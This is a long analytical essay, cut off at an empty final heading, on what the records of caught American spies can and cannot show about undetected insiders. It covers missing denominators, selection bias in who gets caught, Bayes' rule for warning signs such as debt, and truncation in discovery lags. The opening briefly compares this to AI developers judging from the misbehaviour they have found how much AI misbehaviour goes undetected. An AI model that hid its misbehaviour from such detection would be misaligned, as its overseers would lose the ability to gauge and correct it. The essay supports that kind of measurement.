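# What caught insiders reveal about the undetected: selection bias and missing denominators

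## What is missing when every known betrayer is one who was caught?

An insider is a person to whom an organisation has given access and trust that they could use against it. Some insiders do this for years. John Walker, a US Navy radioman who handled ciphers, had been spying for about 20 years when investigators caught him in 1985. Governments and researchers study such people to learn how common betrayal is and how well security measures detect it, but they can study only those who were caught. There are no case files on the others, and nobody knows how many there are. Developers of AI systems now face the same problem when they use the misbehaviour they have found to judge how much they have missed.

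The US Defense Department set up a research centre, PERSEREC, in response to the Walker case, and the centre keeps a database of American spies. Herbig (2017) used it in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* to describe 209 Americans who spied against their country, or tried to, in those years. She worked from open sources such as press reports and biographies, and she writes that there are undoubtedly cases the public has not heard of, "and still more that have not been uncovered".

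### From a betrayal to an entry in the database

Before a case can enter the database, someone has to notice that something is wrong, and someone has to tie it to a person. In the late 1970s the US government tried William Kampiles, a junior CIA employee who had taken the manual for a reconnaissance satellite and sold it to a Soviet attaché for $3,000. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), an earlier study of the same database, reports that a search found thirteen copies of the manual missing from the agency. Kampiles accounted for one. Clerks may have misfiled the other twelve, or someone may have sold them too, but a missing copy can't become a case unless it is tied to a person.

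Identifying a spy is not enough either, because the authorities have to act on it. In 1946, William Weisband told the Soviets that American codebreakers were reading their cables. The FBI identified him in 1953 through that same codebreaking project, known as Venona. He refused to confess, prosecutors would not reveal the project in open court, and he served one year in jail for contempt. Theodore Hall, a physicist who gave the Soviets atomic bomb secrets, escaped trial for much the same reason, and the public learned about him only in 1996.

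Then the case has to become public. Marta Velazquez worked for a series of US government agencies while spying for Cuba. The FBI learned of her in 2002, and prosecutors obtained an indictment in 2004 but kept it sealed until 2013. For those nine years, outside researchers had no way to count her, even though the government had identified and charged her.

Last come the database's own rules. Herbig includes American citizens who fall into one of five groups:

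- people convicted of espionage, of conspiring or attempting to commit it, or who admitted intending it
- people who killed themselves before a trial or sentence was complete
- people never prosecuted although clear evidence existed, for instance because they defected, died or received immunity
- people who faced espionage-related charges but bargained their way to a lesser offence
- people charged as unregistered agents of a foreign power, where evidence shows that they gathered information for it

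These rules include some people who never handed anything over. In the 2002 edition, 39 of the 150 spies had failed at the first attempt. The rules also exclude some who did great damage, such as Weisband and Hall, who are not among the 209 because PERSEREC files wartime spies separately.

The number of people listed rose from 117 in 1992 to 150 in 2002, 173 in 2008 and 209 in the latest edition. Even the count of people who began spying before 1990 rose, from 130 in the 2002 edition to 142 in the latest. Some of those added had only recently come to light. Others were added because new material on old cases became available, and the rules for inclusion had also widened.

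Researchers disagree about how many cases the authorities know about but keep quiet. Herbig and Wiskoff state that classified government records hold more cases than they could describe. Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, a study for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects few such cases, because announcing catches helps the Justice Department justify its budgets and deter future spies. His reasoning is stronger for his own period, which starts in 1990, than for the early Cold War. But the Velazquez case falls within that period and counts against his argument, which also has no bearing on spies the government has not found.

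The filters also remove some kinds of cases more than others. In 1954 the CIA and the Justice Department secretly agreed that the CIA alone would decide whether to report its own people for crimes, including espionage. The agreement lasted until 1976. Of the 22 people in the 2002 database whom the government prosecuted between 1950 and 1965, five were civilians from intelligence agencies or the State Department, and none of them came from the CIA. CIA officers of the period may seldom have committed espionage, and Herbig and Wiskoff note that the KGB was concentrating on military personnel overseas. But the list would look much the same if CIA officers had done so more often. This is selection bias, the distortion that arises when the cases one can study differ systematically from those one cannot. It affects conclusions about what spies are like as well as how many there are.

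### How far the definition moves the count

Nowrasteh counts 1,485 identified spies on American soil between 1990 and 2019, while Herbig counts 67 people who began spying between 1990 and 2015. The first count is about 22 times the second, but hardly any of the difference comes from how many Americans betrayed a trust.

Most of it comes from his definition of a spy, which is deliberately broad because he considers overcounting the lesser error. Of the 1,485 people he counts, 815 broke arms export laws, and 281 of those were supplying people in Mexico, probably mostly drug cartels. Excluding the arms exporters leaves 670 people. Of these, 274 spied on the government rather than on companies, and 139 of the 274 were Americans by birth.

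Even Nowrasteh's 139 is about twice Herbig's 67, but the two figures measure different things. Nowrasteh dates a case by the first known contact with law enforcement or by the indictment, whereas Herbig dates it by when the spying began. A spy who started in 1975 and first had contact with the FBI in 1994 therefore falls within Nowrasteh's period. Nowrasteh also includes offences, such as bribery, that Herbig's criteria do not mention, but his 139 excludes naturalised citizens, whom Herbig counts. Any count of known spies depends on similar choices about which cases to include and how to date them.

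### What a count can and cannot fix

Even if the definition is settled, two totals are still missing. They are the number of people who held trust and could have betrayed it, and the number who did betray it, caught or not. Each is a missing denominator, an unknown total needed to turn the count of known cases into a rate. Dividing the known cases by everyone who held trust would give the share of trusted people who betrayed and were caught. Dividing by everyone who betrayed would give the share of betrayers who were caught, which is what a security service would most like to know about itself.

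The base rate is the share of all trusted people (or, for AI systems, of all runs) that in fact betray or misbehave, caught or not. The detection probability is the chance that anyone ever discovers a given betrayal. With these two terms the relation is simple:

**known cases = trusted people × base rate × detection probability**

For a public list such as PERSEREC's, the last factor also has to cover the later filters, because the list omits spies whom the FBI has found but not announced.

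The count on the left fixes only the product on the right. Take the 209 cases and try different values for the last factor:

| Assumed detection probability | Betrayers in all | Never caught |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 232 | 23 |
| 50% | 418 | 209 |
| 10% | 2,090 | 1,881 |

Every row fits the record. Suppose 10 million people held positions of trust over the whole period. In the top row, about one in 43,000 of them was a traitor, and the security services caught nearly all the traitors. In the bottom row, about one in 4,800 was a traitor, and the services missed nine out of ten. The same 209 names appear in the files either way, so reading the files more closely will not by itself show which row is true. That requires evidence about detection from a source other than the list of people caught.

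Nowrasteh carefully limits his estimate to known cases. He estimates that about one US-born person in 13.1 million each year spied, or broke a related law, "and was identified". This figure is a yearly base rate already multiplied by a detection probability, so quoting it without "and was identified" makes it a much stronger claim.

The same problem spoils comparisons over time. In the 1980s the authorities arrested 62 Americans for espionage-related crimes, and the country took fright. Herbig and Wiskoff argue that the main cause of the apparent peaks and valleys in American spying was a change in prosecution policy. Until the late 1970s officials had preferred to neutralise spies quietly. From 1977 the Justice Department pressed to try them, and new laws in 1978 and 1980 made wiretaps easier to obtain and secrets easier to protect in court. The Reagan administration also claimed to have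 doubled the number of people working on counterespionage between 1981 and 1985. All of this raises the last factor in the equation. (The authors do not think the surge was all appearance. An unusual number of young servicemen made clumsy attempts in those years, and agents intercepted many of them at once.)

After 1985 the number of known active spies fell back. Fewer people may have betrayed, but over the same years the Defense Department cut its security clearances from 4.3 million to 2.1 million, which reduced the first factor. Because two of the three factors changed, we cannot tell from the count what happened to the third.

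### Dividing by the people with clearances

A crude estimate of the rate of known spies divides the 209 cases by the number of people eligible for a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified material. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *2015 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* counted 4,249,053 eligible people on 1 October 2015. That gives 4.9 known spies per 100,000 people, or one in 20,300. If the detection probability were 10%, the base rate would be about one in 2,000.

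These figures are wrong regardless of how many betrayers went undetected. The 209 cases accumulated over 68 years, while the 4.2 million is a count from a single day. A soldier who received a clearance in 1955 and left the army in 1958 had the chance to betray secrets, and if he was caught doing so, he is included in the 209 but not in the 4.2 million.

The proper denominator for a 68-year count is everyone who held a clearance at any point in those years. Suppose the number of holders had stayed at 4 million and people had kept their clearances for ten years on average. About 400,000 newcomers would have replaced leavers each year, so about 31 million people would have held a clearance, and one in 150,000 of them would be a known case. With an average of twenty years, the total would be nearer 18 million, and the known cases one in 84,000. The simple division therefore overstates the known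 rate by a factor of roughly four to seven. Dividing by years of clearance-holding, 272 million if there were always 4 million holders, gives one known case per 1.3 million years, but that is a yearly rate, not the share of people who ever betray.

Records cannot yet replace the suppositions. No comprehensive count of clearance holders existed before 2010, according to *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Government auditors had estimated 3.2 million for 1993, and their 2009 estimate of 2.4 million turned out to be far too low. The Cold War total may have been higher than any official figure since. The total also fluctuates, peaking at 5.1 million in 2013 and then falling two years in a row, according to FAS's *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*. Most of the 2015 drop came from cleaning up Defense Department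 records, including removing people who had left the military or died.

Adding up the yearly approvals does not work either. ODNI reports 638,679 approvals for fiscal year 2015, but that figure mixes new clearances with renewals because some record systems cannot separate them. More recently, *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that 63% of 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies, including counts of clearance holders, were inaccurate or incomplete.

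Clearance holders are the wrong denominator for some of the spies. Herbig shows that 62 of the 209 held no clearance when they began spying. Of those 62, 21 had an accomplice with access, and ten sold what they remembered from earlier jobs. The record is unclear for nine more spies, which leaves 138 who certainly held a clearance. The denominator also includes people without access, since about a third of the 4.2 million clearance holders were eligible for classified material but had no current access.

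### What the known cases do establish

The known cases prove that trusted people betray, and that some pass background checks while doing so. Herbig and Wiskoff found at least six spies whose clearances the government granted or renewed while they were actively spying. James Hall, an army warrant officer, passed two reinvestigations while selling documents to the Soviet and East German services. Calculating how often checks miss a working spy would also require the total number of working spies who went through them, which the known cases don't provide.

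The known cases show that at least 209 Americans met the database's criteria between 1947 and 2015. The true total could be anywhere from 209 up to the number of people who were ever in a position to betray.

Even the minimum depends on the verdicts being right. Nowrasteh cites Sergey Aleynikov, who was sentenced to eight years for stealing trade secrets before an appeals court unanimously threw out his conviction. Nowrasteh thinks other innocent people are probably still in prison. A few such mistakes among the 209 would lower the minimum by the same number, but would not narrow the range above it.

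## How do the caught differ from the uncaught?

Investigators find spies by particular means, such as watching an embassy or listening to a worried colleague, and each of these works better on some people than on others. The known cases are therefore not a random sample of all spies, and their ages, debts and motives may be a poor guide to those of spies who were never caught.

### Who gets caught by which route

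In *Cold War Spies*, Taylor and Snow (1997) studied 139 Americans charged with spying and found at least 16 who, since 1976, had phoned or walked into the Soviet embassy to offer secrets for sale. Each time, the FBI knew of the approach, met the seller, bought what he had and arrested him. Another man threw a package of secrets over the embassy wall with a note asking for money, but the Soviets thought it was a bomb and called the fire department. Robert Haguewood told a stranger in a bar, who was an off-duty policeman, that he wanted to sell secrets to the Soviets.

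It would be easy to conclude that nobody gets past a watched embassy. But a caller whom the FBI missed would appear in the data only if something else exposed him later, and some callers did get through. Of the spies in Herbig's database who began between 1947 and 1979, 17 made their first contact through a foreign embassy. Agents stopped only six spies from that whole period before they had passed anything, so at least 11 of the 17 delivered. (Some of the embassies may have been abroad, where the FBI had less chance to watch them.)

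Stings and embassy surveillance mostly catch volunteers, because a volunteer has to make himself known to a buyer. A recruit doesn't, since the foreign service approaches him and then gives him a handler. *Why Spy Now?* (Wilder 2017), an article in the CIA's journal, points out that the handler's aim is to keep the spy undetected.

*Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992), the first study of the PERSEREC database, shows clear differences between people who were intercepted at their first attempt and those who were not. The database then held 117 people. Agents intercepted 32 of the 73 volunteers at their first attempt (44%), but only three of the 43 recruits (7%). They intercepted ten of the 13 most junior enlisted men and none of the 11 senior sergeants, petty officers and warrant officers. They also intercepted 37% of those who began in the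 United States, compared with 14% of those who began abroad.

All 43 recruits were eventually discovered, or they would not be in the database. So these figures show that recruits more often survive the first contact. It is reasonable to infer that they also more often escape detection for good, but the figures do not show this.

Other spies give themselves away to the people around them. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a salary of $62,000. Herbig found reports of unexplained affluence for 44 of her 209 spies. But colleagues seldom report what they see, and she cites research that found the rate of reporting "extremely low". Relatives may be more willing to report. John Walker's former wife called the FBI after he stopped paying her, and he later maintained that he was caught only because he could no longer afford to buy her silence.

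*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) examined 83 people convicted of removing Defense Department material and found that nearly a quarter had discussed it with someone who was neither a handler nor an accomplice. A spy who hides the money, tells nobody and stays on good terms with his wife is much less likely to be exposed by people he knows, although a defector from the other side may still name him.

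Among the caught spies in Wood and Wiskoff's data, those who delivered something were older than those whom agents intercepted (a median age of 31 against 23) and better educated, and fewer had a record of heavy drinking or drug use (27% against 49%). If these differences reflect how hard a spy is to catch, the uncaught may differ further in the same direction. Taylor and Snow worry about such a person, a sharp spy with good tradecraft (the practical skills of secret work). But the uncaught may also include people with no skill who sold one document, got scared and stopped.

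### Why a rise in interceptions is hard to read

The share of spies whom agents stop before they pass any information looks like a direct measure of how well detection works. Herbig gives these figures:

| Began spying | Known spies | Intercepted before passing anything | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–79 | 68 | 6 | 9% |
| 1980–89 | 74 | 29 | 39% |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 19 | 28% |

Herbig attributes the apparent fourfold improvement in counterintelligence in the 1980s to that decade's young military volunteers, who usually failed.

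Taylor and Snow give the authorities more credit. They find a similar rise, from 23% caught at the first attempt before 1978 to 38% afterwards, and argue that the 1978 wiretap law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, played a large part. The secret court it set up approved an average of 530 surveillances a year between 1980 and 1994, compared with an average of 177 a year that attorneys general approved without warrants between 1965 and 1974. Wood and Wiskoff call inept spies and better counterintelligence "equally likely" explanations.

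Herbig's figures rule out one simple version of the first explanation, that the share of interceptions rose only because volunteers became more common. Volunteers rose from 51% of known spies in the first period to 64% in the second. Even if agents had intercepted every volunteer and no recruits in both periods, that shift would have raised the share of interceptions by only 13 percentage points, while the actual rise was 30.

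The volunteers became easier to catch, the FBI became better at catching them, or both. The first may well be true, since 55% of the 1980s spies were under 30 when they began, against 38% of the earlier group. But the main evidence that they were clumsy is that they failed, and they would also have failed more often if the FBI had improved, so we can't separate the two explanations using these figures.

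The 9% may also be too low, given the earlier preference for dealing with spies quietly. A would-be spy who had not yet sold anything was probably among the easiest to discharge without publicity.

The denominator also contains only known spies. Wood and Wiskoff counted 48 people who had begun since 1980, of whom agents had intercepted 28, or 58%. Herbig's later count for the 1980s has 74 people, of whom agents intercepted 29, or 39%. In about 25 years the number of known failures rose by one, while the number of known successes rose from 20 to 45. Some of the additions reflect wider rules for inclusion, but one would expect known successes to rise more, because the authorities know about an interception on the day they make it, whereas a successful spy enters the count only when someone finds him.

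Wood and Wiskoff recognized that more spies from earlier decades might turn up, and wrote that their fundamental findings would stand unless the number was large. Enough turned up to change this figure. Counting any spies from the 1980s who are still undetected would lower the share again, and there has been less time for later discoveries to lower the 28% for the most recent group.

### What debt among spies says about people in debt

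Debt is a familiar warning sign to security officers. Herbig found reports of debt trouble for 68 of the 209 spies, or 33%. How worried should an officer be if she learns that a clerk is in debt?

The 33% is the chance that a known spy was in debt. The officer needs the chance that a person in debt is a spy, which also depends on how many loyal people are in debt. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, connects the two:

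**risk for a person in debt = base rate × (share of betrayers in debt ÷ share of all staff in debt)**

Imagine an organisation with a million trusted staff, of whom 100 are betrayers, so that the base rate is one in 10,000. Assume for the moment that Herbig's 33% holds for all betrayers, caught or not. Then 33 of the 100 are in debt, and the answer turns on their loyal colleagues:

| Loyal colleagues in debt | All staff in debt | Betrayers among them | Risk for a person in debt |
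|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | about 150,000 | 33 | 1 in 4,500 |
| 33% | about 330,000 | 33 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | about 500,000 | 33 | 1 in 15,200 |

In the top row, debt more than doubles the estimated risk, though nearly all of the 150,000 people in debt are still loyal. In the middle row, it makes no difference. In the bottom row, the clerk in debt is less likely to be a betrayer than the average employee. Herbig's figure is the same in all three rows, and she does not report how common debt was among the spies' loyal colleagues.

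The 33% is uncertain because Herbig took it mostly from printed accounts that appeared after the event, and she describes the data as incomplete. Reporters also examine a known spy's finances more closely than anyone examines a loyal clerk's. Jaros and colleagues, by contrast, found that financial problems were among the least common warning signs in their 83 cases. They used a narrower set of cases and coded behaviour against the official grounds for refusing a clearance, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but they would give a security officer very different ideas about debt as a warning sign.

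Caught betrayers may well be more likely to be in debt than uncaught ones. A person who needs money quickly may take more risks to get it. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer in serious financial trouble, offered radar secrets for $25,000 to an FBI agent who he believed was from the KGB. In Wood and Wiskoff's data, money was a motive for 52% of all the spies but for 72% of those intercepted at the first attempt. Security officers who regard debt as a warning sign will also look harder at people who have it.

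If 20 of the same 100 betrayers were in debt, and 20% of loyal staff were too, debt would not help distinguish betrayers from loyal staff. But if investigators caught half of the betrayers in debt and only a quarter of the others, they would catch 10 out of 20 and 20 out of 80. Of the 30 caught, 10 would be in debt, or 33%, which is about the same as Herbig's figure.

An analyst who compared this 33% with the 20% among loyal staff would estimate the risk that a person in debt is a spy at one in 6,000, when it is still one in 10,000. Even though she surveyed loyal staff and applied Bayes' rule correctly, she would be wrong because she treated a sign of being caught as a sign of being a spy.

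Case files may also understate how common debt is among spies. A spy who uses the money from spying to pay off his debts may attract less attention than one who buys a new car, in which case investigators would miss more of the indebted spies.

This kind of error can reinforce itself, because investigators who learn from past cases what a spy looks like, and then search for people who fit, will tend to find new cases that confirm the picture. James Angleton ran the CIA's counterintelligence for two decades. Over that period, by Taylor and Snow's count, ideology became less common as a motive for American spies and other motives became more common. Taylor and Snow report a reviewer's suggestion that the agency may have struggled to find people like Ames, who spied for money, while it was searching for people like Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer drawn to communism in his youth.

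### Has anyone studied the loyal employees?

The people who compile these datasets acknowledge that uncaught spies are missing from them. Taylor and Snow included only people whom the government had charged, and they write that "undetected traitors are not included". Wood and Wiskoff say it is impossible to know from their sources how many spies remain uncaught. Wilder says the CIA's psychological account of spies "only describes those who get caught". She adds that many people show the common warning signs and never spy.

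None of these studies compares spies with a group of loyal colleagues. Wood and Wiskoff compare intercepted spies with successful ones, and soldiers with civilians, but all of them are spies. Herbig compares the education of recent spies with census figures for American adults, who are a poor stand-in for people with security clearances.

Jaros and colleagues recorded up to 392 facts about each of their 83 offenders and none about anyone else. They report that 78% of the offenders showed at least one of ten warning behaviours or circumstances, including significant life events as well as suspicious planning. That percentage may not be unusually high, because many loyal employees must also go through a significant life event over a few years.

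After Ames's arrest, the CIA surveyed 1,790 randomly chosen employees, but according to Wilder the survey was about their attitudes and opinions on security. They considered debt one of the lesser pressures that lead people to spy. If the CIA had also asked whether they were in debt themselves, their answers could have supplied the figure missing from the Bayes calculation.

NOIR4USA's *How Core Psychology Also Explains Why People Do Not Become Insider Spies* proposes asking cleared people who have stayed loyal, especially those who were seriously tempted, "why didn't you do it?" Those who were tempted would make a better comparison with caught spies than employees in general would, because they faced similar pressures. However, researchers would have to take the answers on trust, and an undetected spy in the sample would presumably also claim to have resisted.

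Some psychologists have begun to make such comparisons. In one pilot, staff believed to be loyal scored lowest on an index of insider risk, staff referred for investigation scored higher, and known offenders scored highest. This addresses the first difficulty in the debt example, the lack of a figure for loyal colleagues, but not the second, because the known offenders are still only those who were discovered.

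### Learning from a failure without knowing how common it is

A security officer might reply that she doesn't need a representative sample. She wants to know how a spy got round the safeguards, and a single case can show her that.

Randy Jeffries was a messenger at a Washington firm that transcribed secret testimony for Congress and federal agencies. In 1985 he took home classified pages he was supposed to destroy and offered them to the Soviets. According to Herbig, the case revealed that the firm had been lying to government inspectors about its security, and the inspectors then changed their procedures. They had good reason to do so, however many similar thefts had gone undetected.

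The same is true of building exits. Offenders in the study by Jaros and colleagues most often carried the material out of the building, usually in something like a bag or briefcase. Brian Regan took out more than 20,000 pages in his gym bag. In 1985 a commission had recommended making bags subject to search at Defense Department sites, but the department had not adopted the idea, presumably because it was impractical. Jaros and colleagues recommend random inspections and fewer places to print, and the case for both rests on the fact that people can carry secrets out in a bag.

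Caught cases are less useful for deciding which weakness matters most. They show the gaps that caught spies used, so a department that can afford only one repair may fix one of those while uncaught spies are using another. They also leave out the times when someone recognised a threat early and dealt with it, which Wilder notes are hard for organisations to detect and measure. An inquiry can establish that managers overlooked a spy's debts, but to judge how much that mattered, investigators would also need to know how often managers noticed other people's debts and whether stepping in helped.

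Spies can study the caught cases too. Wilder reports that Ames's arrest prompted Harold Nicholson, another CIA officer, to start spying and try to "do better" at not getting caught. The FBI arrested Nicholson about two and a half years after he began.

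## What can the delay before discovery tell us?

Harold Nicholson spied for about two and a half years before his arrest, and other spies have gone undetected for decades. Case files usually record when the spying began and when it was discovered, so the delay is one of the few things about detection that anyone can measure from known cases alone. A shorter average delay may mean that a security service is getting better at catching spies, or that more spies are escaping detection altogether.

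### When the spying stops and when someone finds out

Discovery lag is the time from the first act of betrayal to its discovery. Career length is the time during which a person actively betrayed, and it can end long before anyone finds out. Four American cases show how far apart the two can be:

| | First act | Last known act | Arrest | Discovery lag, to arrest | Time active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
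| Robert Hanssen | 1979 | 2001 | February 2001 | about 21 years | 9 or 10 years |
| Ana Montes | 1984 | 2001 | September 2001 | about 17 years | about 17 years |
| Manuel Rocha | 1973 | not public | December 2023 | about 50 years | not public |
| Robert Lipka | 1965 | 1974 | February 1996 | about 30 years | 2 to 9 years |

Hanssen was an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008), an earlier report on the PERSEREC database, divides his spying into three periods: 1980 to 1981, 1985 to 1991, and 1999 to 2001, though its tables put his start in 1979. He wasn't spying for more than half of the time between his first espionage and his arrest. The FBI spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer for what Hanssen had done. It identified Hanssen only after paying a former KGB officer for a file that included a recording of Hanssen's voice.

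Montes, who analysed Cuban affairs for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), spied for Cuba without a long break, so her lag and her spying career are about equal in length. Herbig lists her as starting in 1980, but American prosecutors date her first meeting with Cuban intelligence officers to December 1984, when Marta Velazquez introduced her to them. A colleague reported his suspicions of Montes in 1996, and a security officer interviewed her but took the matter no further. Four years later the security officer learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington, and he remembered her.

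Rocha, a former American ambassador to Bolivia, pleaded guilty in 2024 to secretly working for Cuba, which he had done since 1973. The FBI has said only that it received information about him. In November 2022, two decades after he left the State Department in 2002, an undercover agent posing as a Cuban intelligence officer contacted him, and Rocha spoke of decades of service. Prosecutors have revealed little about what he passed to Cuba or when, so the public record shows the delay before his discovery but not how long he was active as a spy.

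Lipka was a 19-year-old soldier working as a clerk at the National Security Agency (NSA) when he began selling documents to the KGB. He left the agency in 1967, complaining that the KGB paid too little for the risk, and broke off contact in 1974. Over the next twenty years, according to Herbig, he remarried, had three children, ran a coin shop and taught high school. In 1993 an FBI agent posing as a Russian knocked on his door, and Lipka incriminated himself. The FBI first credited his former wife, who had known about the spying from the start. Later it emerged that his name was in files that Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB officer, had smuggled out in 1992. The same files exposed Melita Norwood in Britain.

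Lipka's spying career was short because he stopped when he no longer thought the money was worth the risk, not because he was caught. A fall in career lengths may therefore mean only that spies are giving up sooner. The long delay before his discovery is little evidence about security at the NSA after 1967, because he no longer worked there.

His lag depended partly on when a KGB officer chose to defect, and this is common. *Be Aware*, a Military.com guide to how spies get caught, attributes about half of the arrests of Americans with clearances to defectors or to sources inside the foreign service. In those cases the lag is largely the time before such a source came forward. A single well-placed defector could shorten it even if the checks at home had not improved.

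### Why quick catches need not mean many catches

The same guide warns readers that spies are likely to be caught through routine counterintelligence work. It cites figures for cleared Americans arrested for espionage over twenty years: 26% were arrested before they could do any damage and 47% during their first year. These percentages cover only people who were arrested, so a service that catches very few spies could report the same figures if it caught them early.

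A simple model shows how. Suppose that a spy whom nobody has yet discovered faces two risks. At a yearly rate *h*, investigators discover him. At a yearly rate *e*, his case passes beyond discovery, because he dies, for example, or because someone burns the only file that names him. The case ends with whichever comes first. If both rates stay constant, then:

**share of spies ever caught = h ÷ (h + e)**

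**average lag among the caught = 1 ÷ (h + e)**

The share of spies caught depends on the ratio of the two rates, but the lag depends only on their sum. When *e* is high, a case that investigators don't solve early usually becomes impossible to solve, so nearly all the spies they catch are caught early.

Now take two services whose caught spies lasted five years on average. The two rates must then add up to 0.2. In the first service *h* is 0.18 and *e* is 0.02, and in the second the figures are the other way round. If 1,000 people spy against each, the model gives these results:

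| | First service | Second service |
|---|---|---|
| Caught within 1 year | 163 | 18 |
| Caught within 5 years | 569 | 63 |
| Caught within 10 years | 778 | 86 |
| Ever caught | 900 | 100 |
| Never caught | 100 | 900 |
| Average lag among the caught | 5 years | 5 years |

Suppose one service catches 90% of its spies and another catches 10%, but in both, 18% of those who are eventually caught are caught within a year, 63% within five years and 86% within ten. Even with a complete list of the delays before discovery, we could not tell which service was which.

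The number of catches differs greatly, but as with the 209 known cases, that number is useful only if we know how many people spied.

Changes in the lag are no easier to interpret. Suppose that *h* and *e* are both 0.10, so the service catches half of its spies after an average of five years. If the average lag later falls to four years, the two rates now add up to 0.25. The service is catching 60% of its spies if *h* has risen to 0.15, but only 40% if *e* has risen to 0.15 instead, perhaps because spies have started using self-deleting messages.

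Real rates are not constant. Spies who survive their first approach to an embassy are presumably harder to catch than those who don't, and a defector can expose several people at once. But a more realistic model would have more unknowns, and the lags of caught spies would still provide no information about *e*. Estimating *e* would require knowing how many cases had gone cold, and those cases are missing from the files.

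### The fall in long careers

The PERSEREC figures contain a trend that looks encouraging. Herbig found that 37% of the known spies who began between 1947 and 1979 had careers of five years or more. For those who began in the 1980s the share was 26%, and for those who began in 1990 or later it was 18%. She called this a "heartening finding for counterespionage". Her counts are as follows:

| Began spying | 1947–79 | 1980–89 | 1990–2015 |
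|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted before passing anything | 6 | 29 | 19 |
| Spied for less than 1 year | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| Spied for 1 to 4.9 years | 23 | 16 | 22 |
| Spied for 5 years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 |
| All known spies | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Long careers as a share of all | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| Long careers as a share of those who passed information | 40% | 42% | 25% |

The last row leaves out people whom agents stopped at the first attempt. Among those who passed something, the share with long careers did not fall between the first group and the second. The apparent drop in the 1980s came from the many interceptions in that decade. Those interceptions may be good news, subject to the doubts already discussed about what they mean, but they don't show how soon a spy who got past the first contact was caught.

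That leaves the fall from 42% to 25% in the group that began in 1990 or later. This group had also had the least time to be found out. The 2017 report could include someone who began in 2003 and was caught in 2004, but not someone who began the same year and kept going until 2020. Statisticians call this right truncation, which means that a dataset misses cases discovered only after the data were collected. It removes long careers far more often than short ones.

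To see how large the effect can be, suppose that 1,000 people begin spying at an even pace over 25 years. Their careers last five years on average, with the same chance of ending in any year, and every career ends in discovery. Of these people, 368 (37%) will spy for five years or more. By the end of the 25 years, investigators will have discovered 801 spies, 222 of whom had careers that long, so an analyst who looks only at the discovered spies will report a share of 28%. The other 199 are still active, and 146 of them will have careers of five years or more.

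In Herbig's first two groups together, 41% of those who passed information had long careers. If the true share had stayed at 41%, then by the same calculation it would appear as about 31% in a group observed for only 25 years. That is about 15 of 48 people, and Herbig found 12. Truncation could therefore account for most of the fall, and the remaining difference of three people is too small to support any conclusion. The calculation assumes that people are discovered on the day their careers end. Cases like Lipka's, in which discovery came decades later, would make the distortion worse.

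### What happened to the earlier groups

PERSEREC has published these counts several times, so it is possible to check whether a group's long careers did in fact surface late. Herbig and Wiskoff used the same starting periods in 2002, as did Herbig in 2008. Each cell below gives the number with careers of five years or more, out of all those known to have passed information:

| Began spying | 2002 report | 2008 report | 2017 report |
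|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–79 | 22 of 59 (37%) | 23 of 60 (38%) | 25 of 62 (40%) |
| 1980–89 | 9 of 36 (25%) | 15 of 41 (37%) | 19 of 45 (42%) |
| 1990 onwards | 1 of 16 (6%) | 7 of 31 (23%) | 12 of 48 (25%) |

In 2002, spies who began in the 1980s seemed much less likely than their predecessors to have long careers, with only 25% having done so. By 2017 that share had risen to 42%, slightly above the earlier generation's. In the 2017 report, the share for spies who began in 1990 or later is 25%, the same as the 1980s group's in 2002. It may not rise in the same way, but nobody could have predicted the 1980s group's rise from the 2002 figures.

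Between the 2008 and 2017 reports, the number of known spies who had begun before 1990 grew by six. All six were added to the count of careers lasting five years or more, while the counts of interceptions and shorter careers did not change.

Only some of them were late discoveries. A month after the 2008 report appeared, the FBI arrested Ben-Ami Kadish, who had begun passing documents to Israel in 1979. In 2009 it arrested Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn, whose work for Cuba Herbig dates from 1980. The FBI had known about Velazquez since 2002, but her case became public only later. Herbig dates the arrests of the remaining two, Amen Ahmed Ali and Dongfan Chung, to 2006, so they were probably added to the database because of new material or broader inclusion rules. The rules had also changed between 2002 and 2008, when PERSEREC began to include unregistered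 foreign agents, but several of the people added in 2008 had clearly come to light since the previous report. For example, the FBI arrested Chi Mak in 2005, an engineer who had been sending naval technology to China since 1983.

The 2017 report lists a starting date and an arrest date for each person (for a few, the second date marks a defection or a death), which allows a fairer comparison between generations. Of the 68 people who began between 1947 and 1979, 46 had been arrested by the end of 1979. Ten of those 46, or 22%, were arrested five years or more after their first act. An analyst with complete arrest records at the end of 1979 would have reported 22%. The other 22 people were discovered later, nearly all of them after five years or more, which raised the share for the whole group to 43%.

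For people who began in 1990 or later, as known at the end of 2015, the share is 18% or 19%, depending on one starting date that is recorded too vaguely to settle which. This looks like a great improvement on the 43%, but it is hardly any improvement on the 22%, which comes from the same stage in the earlier generation's history. The earlier group had also had a few more years in which to be found. Limiting it to people who began in 1954 or later, so that both groups cover 26 years, reduces its share to five out of 37, or 14%, which is lower than the recent group's.

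The fall that Herbig found heartening is about what one would expect if nothing had changed. But the data are lags rather than career lengths, and the numbers are small, so they don't show that detection has failed to improve since 1990.

Truncation also distorts counts of how many spies are active. A chart in Herbig's 2008 report shows 13 known spies at work in 2004, 11 in 2005 and two in 2006. The 2017 list contains two more people who began in 2006, and they alone double the figure for that year. The peak count, for 1985, rose from 35 active spies in the 2002 report to 41 in the 2008 report. Herbig wrote in 2008 that the proportions for the recent group might change as more offenders came to light, and she listed unidentified spies as one possible reason for the decline in her chart. The 2017 passage on long careers does not include a similar warning.

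### Correcting for cases that are still to come

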